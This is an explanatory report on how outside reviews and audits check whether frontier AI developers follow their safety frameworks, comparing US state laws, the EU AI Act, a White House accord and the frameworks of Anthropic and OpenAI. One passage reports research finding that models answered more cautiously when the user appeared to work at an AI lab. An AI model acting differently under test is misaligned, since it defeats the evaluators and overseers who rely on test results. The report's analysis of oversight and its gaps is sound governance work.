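5. Outsiders have verified that Tarn's process is among the best anywhere.

Companies often aim for level 3. Tarn skipped a quarter of its meetings, so it would probably get level 2 and fail. This method shows a company what to improve next, but it is expensive and requires someone to define several levels when compliance needs only one. Homewood and colleagues think it probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, and none of their three packages uses it.

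### When the reviewer gets it wrong

A reviewer can mistakenly pass a company that broke its rules or fail one that followed them. Homewood and colleagues call the first a false positive and the second a false negative. Since "positive" could also suggest that the reviewer found a breach, "false pass" and "false failure" are clearer.

False passes can come from small samples, from reviewers who want to keep a large client, and from incomplete records. Tarn supplied the list of twelve releases, so if it left out a version that only its own engineers use, the reviewer would never ask about it. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and overlooks a riskier one.

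False failures often have more ordinary causes. Tarn's monitors may have met in June and forgotten to file the minutes. A reviewer who repeats one of the company's tests may also get a different score even if nobody misreported anything, because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, frontier models' answers vary from one run to the next. A model that scored 69% for Tarn could score 71% for the reviewer and cross a 70% threshold. Assessors have the most reason to repeat tests with results near a threshold, because a small error there could change which safeguards the company must apply.

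A rough calculation shows how much a clean report should reassure a reader. Suppose that 30 of every 100 developers have broken an important rule. A reviewer who samples as Tarn's reviewer did catches 45% of them and wrongly fails 10% of the developers that complied. On average, 16.5 of the 30 rule-breakers and 63 of the 70 others get a clean report. About 21% of the developers with clean reports have therefore broken the rule, compared with 30% of all developers before the review. If a more thorough reviewer caught 90% of the rule-breakers, that share would fall to about 5%. About a third of the developers that the first reviewer fails would have complied.

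Companies can reduce both kinds of error. Homewood and colleagues suggest hiring more than one reviewer and giving reviewers enough information, or at least having them say where it was insufficient. Brundage and colleagues want the company to have a formal chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Tarn's monitors could use that chance to produce any notes they had from June.

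These measures would not help if a model behaves differently under test. Krywko describes research in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. A developer might therefore run every promised test, report the results honestly and still underestimate what its customers can get from the model. The compliance reviewer would be right to pass that developer, since it kept its promises. Repeating the tests might not help if the model responds to the reviewer as it does to the developer's staff.

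### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues classify audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they justify, with higher levels requiring deeper access. These audits are broader than a compliance review, since they cover a company's safety claims and compare its practices with regulations and industry standards as well as its own policies.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Main access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
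|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; organisation chart; signed statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, about $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
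| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; records of computing use; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | AAL-3 access plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

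Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

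For a check on procedure, moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most. AAL-1 auditors can test a model quite thoroughly, but they learn about the company mainly from documents and managers' statements. At AAL-2 they read release checklists and escalation logs, and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. Brundage and colleagues give a hypothetical AAL-2 conclusion in which auditors reproduced the company's internal tests and confirmed that it had followed its release gate, the set of conditions a model must meet before release. An AAL-1 auditor would probably have missed Tarn's June lapse, which an AAL-2 auditor who asked for the minutes would have found.

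The two highest levels are for situations in which outsiders doubt the company's honesty. At AAL-3, auditors would review major releases as they happened, so they could point out the missing safety-case check in June rather than months later. They would also check records of computing power for undisclosed training runs. AAL-4's standard comes from the verification of arms control treaties, and its auditors assume that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. That much effort would probably be excessive for finding missing minutes, but it might be justified if governments had to verify each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

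### Reporting the result and acting on it

The company then has to decide who will see the report. Technology companies often advertise that they meet a security standard such as ISO 27001, but show the detailed audit report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. The minimalist version that Homewood and colleagues propose is similar. In the more ambitious version, the public learns the overall result, while large customers, industry bodies and government agencies receive a private summary. In the comprehensive version, the public gets the summary and the other groups get the detailed results.

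Summaries leave room for selective reporting. "Tarn had four of its five controls in place" and "Tarn failed to check its safety case after giving its model access to the web" could both summarise the same review. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer write the summary, as reviewers often do in finance.

Homewood and colleagues advise companies to decide before the review which actions they would delay if the result were bad. These could include training a model, using it internally, releasing it or switching on a new ability.

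Under the mildest option, the company delays nothing. This gives the company the most flexibility and may appeal to one commissioning its first review, but it creates little pressure to fix anything and gives outsiders little assurance.

The intermediate option is to delay until the company complies in key areas, such as how it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. This puts pressure on the most important procedures without stopping work over every lapse, but its effect depends on which areas the company names. If Tarn names only its threshold decisions, it can release its next update without checking the safety case. If it includes the safety case, it could still hold the three missing meetings in one afternoon, file the minutes and release the update the same day. To guard against that, Tarn could require the reviewer to confirm that the monitors had corrected the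 safety case.

Homewood and colleagues expect the strictest option, delaying release until the company fully complies, to give outsiders the most assurance. But Tarn might then have to hold back a release because of a late form.

### Timing the review

A yearly review covers twelve months of conduct, and the rules may change several times in that period. Anthropic, which has promised a review about once a year, introduced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 and published further versions on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. A reviewer covering the year to 8 July would have to consider six versions, including the 2025 version that applied until February and the one that took effect that day.

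Some of these changes affect what counts as a breach. Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside experts who review the company's Risk Reports, according to Anthropic's updates page. Choosing an expert without the trust's approval would have been allowed on 20 April but not on 5 May. A reviewer who applied the July text to the whole year could therefore report a breach that never happened.

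Anthropic must also publish several documents between annual reviews. It promises a Risk Report every three to six months, but not with every release. However, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it uses a model internally and finds that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These commitments are easy to check because the documents are dated, but an annual reviewer may check them months after people have started using the model.

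Tarn releases an update every month, so a reviewer who reports at the end of December would reveal the June lapse after six more updates. A promised delay could then affect only January's update and later ones. The review could still change how Tarn trains its staff, keeps its records and writes next year's controls.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, a training run or a serious incident would each trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the model's settings and behaviour. At Tarn, an annual reviewer could confirm that the company still has two safety-case monitors, while an automatic alert could notify the monitors of the browsing tool the day it went live.

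Audit conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed. Each certificate would specify the model version, safety settings and type of deployment it covered, so Tarn's would lapse when the browsing tool was switched on, until someone reviewed the change. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not agreed on which changes to an AI system are big enough to require a new review, and requiring one for every small update would leave Tarn almost permanently under review.

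Homewood and colleagues favor annual reviews because they doubt that more frequent ones would justify the extra burden. They are less enthusiastic about letting companies choose the date, since a company could wait until its record looked good. Reviews before each release could be a heavy burden for a company with many models, but it could limit that burden by keeping the full review annual and testing only a few controls before each release. For Tarn's July update, the reviewer would need to ask for the minutes of the June meeting and would learn that there were none.

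## Which laws and commitments require checks today, and what powers follow?

A developer that commissions its own review chooses the reviewer, the evidence and the date. Tarn's reviewer sees the minutes of the June meeting only if Tarn agrees to hand them over. As of December 2026, nearly all outside checks on frontier developers' procedures still depend on the developer's consent. Illinois has the first American law requiring an annual audit, but the audits do not start until 2028. Governments also have other powers, and the European Commission's go further than any auditor's because it can examine the model as well as the paperwork.

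### A legal duty to follow one's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made published frameworks legally binding. A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The statute lists the subjects to cover, including how the company defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding on a release. The developer decides what the framework says about each subject. Tarn could probably satisfy the law with its single biology exam and its 70% line, provided it ran the exam and applied the line.

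Neither California's law nor New York's requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley, so nobody outside the company has to check that it followed its own procedures. California relies on developers to publish a transparency report with each new model and to submit summaries of risk from internal use and reports of critical safety incidents. Employees can also report problems, and the law protects them from retaliation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's law, SB 53, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. According to the study, California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, so government verification still looks weak.

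Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the statute gives no official the power to hold a release. A developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework. It also violates the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about having followed the framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The rule on statements gives a voluntary review some legal weight. If a reviewer tells Tarn that the promised 14 days of outside testing never happened, and Tarn then announces that it followed its framework, Tarn will struggle to claim good faith. Tarn can avoid this problem by making no such announcement.

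New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, report incidents, register with the state and help pay for the scheme. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. The governor and legislature then agreed amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines, bringing the law close to California's.

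Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, as California does, and adds a requirement to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. LegiScan's summary gives the Act's effective date as 1 January 2027, while Cooley gives 1 January 2028. The dates are consistent if the general duties start first, since Cooley also says that the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later.

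Cooley describes four tasks for the auditor, who has to:

- evaluate whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act;
- assess its internal controls and governance;
- identify material deviations from what the Act requires;
- recommend improvements where appropriate.

The Act requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the audit covers the developer's commitments as well as statutory duties such as reporting a critical incident within 72 hours. Auditors must have relevant expertise, be free of specified conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The Act also sets rules on access and record-keeping. The extent of that access will matter a great deal, because an auditor who saw only board minutes and signed statements would probably have passed Tarn.

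Developers have less room to hide a bad result under the Illinois law than in a voluntary review. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted version, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Reported penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. According to LegiScan's summary, the Act creates no private right of action, so customers and injured people cannot sue under it. Neither LegiScan nor Cooley mentions any power to hold a release.

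An annual audit can reveal a violation as late as an annual review would. If Tarn cancelled its outside testing in June 2028, the attorney general might not hear of it until April 2029. The auditor must also decide whether cancelling one test while keeping dozens of other promises means that Tarn failed to comply "substantially". If the attorney general sues, even the $3 million maximum penalty for a repeat violation equals the cost of only a day and a half of the delay that Tarn avoided.

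The audit's larger effect may come from how others use its report. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to consider the role of legal privilege before the first audit. A company that fears the report has a reason to comply, but also a reason to route sensitive discussions through its lawyers, where an auditor may not have access to them.

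### California regulates the auditors

Illinois requires an audit, while California has so far regulated auditors. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organization (IVO), which the state's Government Operations Agency will credential. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, according to a law-firm summary republished on Mondaq.

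AB 1405 applies to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. SB 53 requires Tarn to follow its framework, so an audit of whether it did would probably count. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before offering or conducting such audits in California. Their reports must describe whether the company adhered to its internal safety standards, and state the limits of the audit and the remedies for any deficiencies. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

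The independence rules exclude three sorts of auditor:

- anyone with a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity;
- anyone who would be evaluating their own earlier work;
- an individual who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months.

The last rule would stop Tarn's former head of safety from leaving in March and returning in June to audit Tarn's safety procedures. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of these requirements. AB 1405 penalizes auditors, who can lose their registration and be referred to the attorney general if they break the rules. A developer that breaks its framework is still liable only under SB 53.

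To become an IVO, an organisation must show expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. It then reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its standards, its governance and any funding that bears on its independence. To avoid duplicate work, the agency must accept audits that meet substantially similar requirements, for example under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The lawyers on Mondaq say that accepting these audits will still require a gap analysis. An ISO 42001 auditor may confirm that Tarn has a sound system for planning tests without checking whether testers got their 14 days in June.

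SB 813's incentive for developers is a possible advantage in lawsuits. If someone sues over harm that a model caused, the fact that the developer had an audit under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The Mondaq summary calls the exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That favours a developer that got a clean report or fixed the problems the auditor found. If a developer released a model despite a bad report, the report would be useful evidence for the plaintiff.

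Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought much of this timetable forward by about a year. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors during 2027 (the Mondaq summary gives both 1 May and 1 December for the register). A developer therefore probably cannot hire a state-credentialed reviewer in December 2026.

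The order also required the agency to consult national experts and send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026. They were to consider whether IVO staff should work on site at frontier developers, and whether IVOs should verify companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Other topics were a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models and the extension of incident reports to cases in which people lose control of a model. On-site staff could report a cancelled test before the release instead of months later. But the recommendations do not bind developers, and neither of the two signed laws gives an IVO the power to stop anything.

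### The European Union can test the model

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most heavily. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider (the company that places the model on the market) must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A provider that follows its own procedure may therefore still break the law if the procedure is too poor to reduce the risks.

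The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Under the safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. At least once a year, the company assesses whether its framework is adequate and has been followed, and it records any departures and the reasons for them.

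The company makes that assessment itself. Under the Code, independent evaluators must test the model alongside the company's own staff, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or the company looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. This is almost the reverse of Illinois, where an outsider checks the company's conduct and the law leaves the choice of model evaluators to the company's framework. The Code's signatories also promise to go ahead with a release only if they themselves have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

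The Commission does not have to accept it. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models, in steps that become more intrusive:

1. It can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. If these are insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It may appoint independent experts, and it can request access to the model and even to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office an alert.
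3. It can ask the provider to reduce a risk, if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
4. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores such a request. The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Tarn's model, with its hidden ability to coach beginners through failed experiments, would pass a compliance review. But the Commission's experts could show the model photographs of failed experiments, watch it help, and conclude that ordinary filters were not enough. Tarn could not rebut that finding with perfect paperwork, though the Commission would have to defend its own view of how much risk is too much.

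The fines could also give Tarn more reason to wait. If its turnover is $2 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is $60 million. Replacing the $1 million fine in the earlier model with this figure raises the cost of a breach that someone discovers and acts on from $51 million to $110 million. If Tarn could not amend its rule, it would then wait once the chance of discovery and action reached about 25%, compared with 55% before. This assumes that Tarn receives the maximum fine and that cancelling the test breaches the Act as well as Tarn's framework. The Commission would have to establish the breach of the Act.

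Despite these powers, a provider does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and signatories normally have until the model goes on the market to give the AI Office their report on its risks. Evaluations take time, and the AI Office may open a dialogue with the provider before making any formal request. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The powers to restrict, withdraw and recall models apply to the European market, so they would do little about a model that only Tarn's engineers use, in an office in California.

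### The White House accord

The federal government in Washington has chosen voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers at length. Each company commits to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
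2. empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems;
3. partner with an outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended";
4. designate an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports of both teams and ensures that the company remedies the problems.

The third layer requires more than a check that staff followed the steps, because a control can run on schedule and still fail. But the company decides what "as intended" means. If Tarn designed its filters to block only explicit requests for weapons, an auditor could find them operating as intended while the model helped a beginner troubleshoot a failed experiment.

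Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review notes that it is not legally binding, carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for the auditor and no testing methods, and it does not require companies to publish the reports. The board committee comes closest to constraining releases, since directors can stop a release that executives want. However, the accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

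A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and a company that tells the public it has independent audits when it has none may be deceiving its customers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that making the commitments public could allow the FTC to punish companies that fail to keep them. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, a commentary on earlier White House pledges, made the same argument but conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" left companies leeway.

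Parts of the accord have the same weakness. The FTC could fairly easily establish that a company never hired an outside auditor, but it would have much more trouble proving that the company's controls were not "robust". Cato asks which agency or document would decide that. The FTC is also a slow way to influence a release, because it can usually seek civil penalties only after a company breaks an order the agency has already obtained against it. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies, which may show how far the agency is willing to go.

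Other federal powers have little to do with procedure. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government can scrutinise frontier models before their public release. It adds that a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by early February 2027. Cato says export controls have already worked as a de facto market ban on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. On that description, the federal government can keep a model off the market without anyone first finding that the developer broke its own rules. Cato objects that the accord sets no limits on such sanctions and leaves the executive wide latitude to impose them.

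### Anthropic's two kinds of review

Anthropic's policy is more detailed than the accord, at least for one of its two outside reviews. Under a two-sentence clause on procedural review, Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it adhered to the policy's main procedural commitments. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, does not define which commitments are the main ones. It sets no conditions on who may do the review or what they may see, and it does not commit Anthropic to publishing the result or delaying anything after a bad one.

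The terms for external review of Risk Reports are much more detailed. Reviewers need experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities and incentives to be candid. Anthropic's example is that they should not depend entirely on continued work from companies like itself. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved cannot have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewer. Reviewers read the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights, and they publish a written assessment of the report's reasoning. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise criticise the report or Anthropic's conduct during the review.

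Anthropic promises this full process only when the Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Otherwise, the policy describes external review as a practice to work towards, although the trust can request a review at any time.

Anthropic has already had parts of its reports reviewed by an outside group. METR's list of publications includes a review of part of the February 2026 report, dated 8 May, and reviews of two sections of the August report, dated 20 October and 5 November. These reviews assess the substance of the reports. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company rested its conclusion mainly on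 a survey of 16 of its own staff. A procedural reviewer could have confirmed that the assessment existed and that the right people had approved it without asking whether a survey of 16 staff was enough to support the conclusion.

The external review and the review by the board and the trust both come after the decision. Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether it is adequate and on any resulting plans to deploy or develop models. They share the report with the board and the trust only after approving it. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that point, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the trust begin theirs.

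The two executives cannot decide alone when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other companies already create. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. A procedural reviewer could check whether they did, but someone still has to judge whether the argument played "a major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of interpreting the policy.

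The policy also promises delay in two cases that depend on competitors. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its competitors past that threshold can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. The policy gives outsiders no power to enforce either promise.

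No procedural review of Anthropic appears to have been published by December 2026. The company's updates page lists versions of the policy, risk reports and a policy on reporting noncompliance, but no procedural review up to its May 2026 entries. METR's list contains none up to early November. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing rules, refers in passing to an "RSP review with METR", but no published procedural review matches that description. Since Anthropic made the commitment no later than May 2025, a first review should have taken place by about mid-2026. It may have happened in private, which the policy allows.

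Even a published review might not cover the document that California can enforce. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it handles requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks. Its *Voluntary commitments* page lists a Frontier Compliance Framework next to the policy. The two documents may overlap, but the annual review covers the Responsible Scaling Policy, while the attorney general can sue over the framework that Anthropic publishes to satisfy SB 53.

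### The regimes compared

| Regime and status in December 2026 | What is checked | Who checks, and with what access | What the public sees | Penalty | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | The developer's own framework | No required outsider. The state receives reports and summaries | Framework and transparency reports | Up to $1m per violation | Only the developer |
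| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer's own framework | No required outsider. The state receives reports | Framework and transparency reports | Up to $1m, then up to $3m | Only the developer |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Compliance with the Act, including the duty to follow the framework | An independent auditor every year, under access rules in the Act | Summary and redacted audit report | Reported at up to $1m, then $3m | Only the developer |
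| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed; auditors must register from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | A registered auditor or an IVO, if the developer hires one | Register of auditors | For auditors: removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Only the developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the Code's commitments for signatories | The Commission, with access to documents, models and source code. Outside evaluators test models under the Code | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
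| White House accord, signed September 2026 | Whether the company's controls operate as intended | An auditor the company chooses, with no access terms | Nothing required | None in the accord. FTC action is possible | Only the company, including its board |
| Anthropic's procedural review, promised about once a year | The policy's main procedural commitments | A third party that Anthropic commissions, with no access terms | Nothing promised, and no published review found | None | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
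| Anthropic's external review of Risk Reports, in use | The quality of the reasoning about risk | Reviewers the trust approves, with a nearly unredacted report | The reviewers' written comments | None | The same two executives, plus the board and the trust when competitors' risks are central to the case |

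## Can a developer follow its procedures and still release what it likes?

Under most of these regimes, the developer decides on the release and also writes the rules a reviewer will use to judge that decision. It can leave itself discretion by writing rules that many different outcomes would satisfy, letting its executives settle the hard questions, or changing the rules.

### Words that many outcomes would satisfy

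OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by known routes, and a "Critical" model opens a route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm before it deploys a High model. It gives pages of example safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and verifying customers' identities, but warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what score it must reach. A reviewer could check whether a safeguard reached that score, but OpenAI publishes no figure beforehand that would show whether staff had set the required score too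 low.

OpenAI uses similarly open language for deciding whether a model has reached a given level. Test results inform the decision, which also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If a model scored above OpenAI's own warning line, but the company concluded from other evidence that it fell short of High, a reviewer would not have found a breach.

Anthropic relies on the phrase "strong argument" in much the same way. It also promises to "make a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost. A reviewer could probably find that Anthropic had broken this promise only if the company had done almost nothing.

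A vague word in a procedure can loosen a deadline. In October 2024 Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed since its last full assessment of a model, and to start a new one if they had. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that if "routinely" means every two months, staff could check after five and a half months, find nothing due, and not check again until seven and a half months. An Anthropic employee replied that the rule already amounted to an assessment every six months. The commentator agreed that this was surely the intention, but wanted a sentence that outsiders could hold the company to. A compliance reviewer would want the same, having to compare the company's conduct with the text.

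The document that California can enforce, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is looser still. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how it meets its duties under California and EU law. It promises "appropriate safety mitigations", tailored "as appropriate", that reduce risks to "acceptable levels". Its highest tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's description of a Critical model almost word for word. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halting development at that point if it has not yet specified adequate safeguards, but the new tier tables contain only descriptions and examples, with no commitment to halt. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework under SB 53, which would be a problem for a state lawyer trying to prove that a safeguard was not "appropriate".

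### Decisions left to executives

At OpenAI, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and recommends whether to deploy. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the panel's members and chair and can approve or reject its recommendations. OpenAI makes that person responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and says they can decide without the panel, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

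Suppose Tarn copied these rules. Its next model scores 74% on the biology exam, above the 70% line, and its safety panel recommends strict filters. The chief executive rejects the recommendation, writes that she accepts the remaining risk, and releases the model with ordinary filters. Tarn now has a test report, a recommendation and a signed decision, which show that every step took place. A reviewer might object that Tarn promised to minimise the risk sufficiently before release. Tarn would answer that the chief executive decides what is sufficient. OpenAI's text gives some support to both sides. If Tarn is right, the chief executive cannot break the central promise as long as she records her decision.

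Coggins and co-authors argued in a 2025 paper that OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee any mitigation of risk. Leadership's power to accept any residual risk is good evidence for their view. The best evidence against it is a security appendix in which OpenAI says it "will require" named practices for High models, such as multi-factor authentication for employees and logs of who had access. A reviewer could check these mitigations. Whether they are guaranteed depends on whether leadership could use its power to accept residual risk to waive them, which OpenAI doesn't address.

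Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have a similar final say, and many of the company's duties depend on its own judgements. For example, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges to be significantly more capable. A reviewer can confirm that Anthropic made no such judgement, but would have to assess the model to say that it should have.

Anthropic does give some of these judgements to more than one person. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that a Risk Report omits too much, which triggers outside review if the report covers a sufficiently capable model. Staff who suspect a breach can take it to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, staff must be able to take it to a board member.

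### The freedom to amend

The executives who want a release can also start the process of changing the rule that blocks it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which are adopted only if the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date", so it could in principle change a rule on the day of a launch. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends for or against a change, and the proposal then goes through "the standard decision-making process", which ends with the chief executive. OpenAI's board would have to step in to stop the change.

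In October 2024, in the first big revision of its procedures, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of evaluations from three months to six, after one round had finished three days late. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. Under the new rule, the late round would have been nearly three months early. The explanation is plausible, but a reviewer applying the new text a year later would have had nothing to report.

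OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of Critical models until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so the halt would end when OpenAI wrote the standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that, in the 2025 text, OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

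The question became practical in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and required stronger safeguards. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

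A reviewer would ask when OpenAI finished specifying its Critical standard, and whether it stopped developing Astra until then. The second question is hard to answer because OpenAI's 2025 text does not specify whether a model counts as reaching a level when OpenAI cannot rule that level out. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated such models as reaching the level in the past "out of an abundance of caution", but it does not make this a rule.

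### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic made the largest amendment so far on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required Anthropic to have the matching level in place when a model reached a given capability. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined, hoping to define them as the technology developed.

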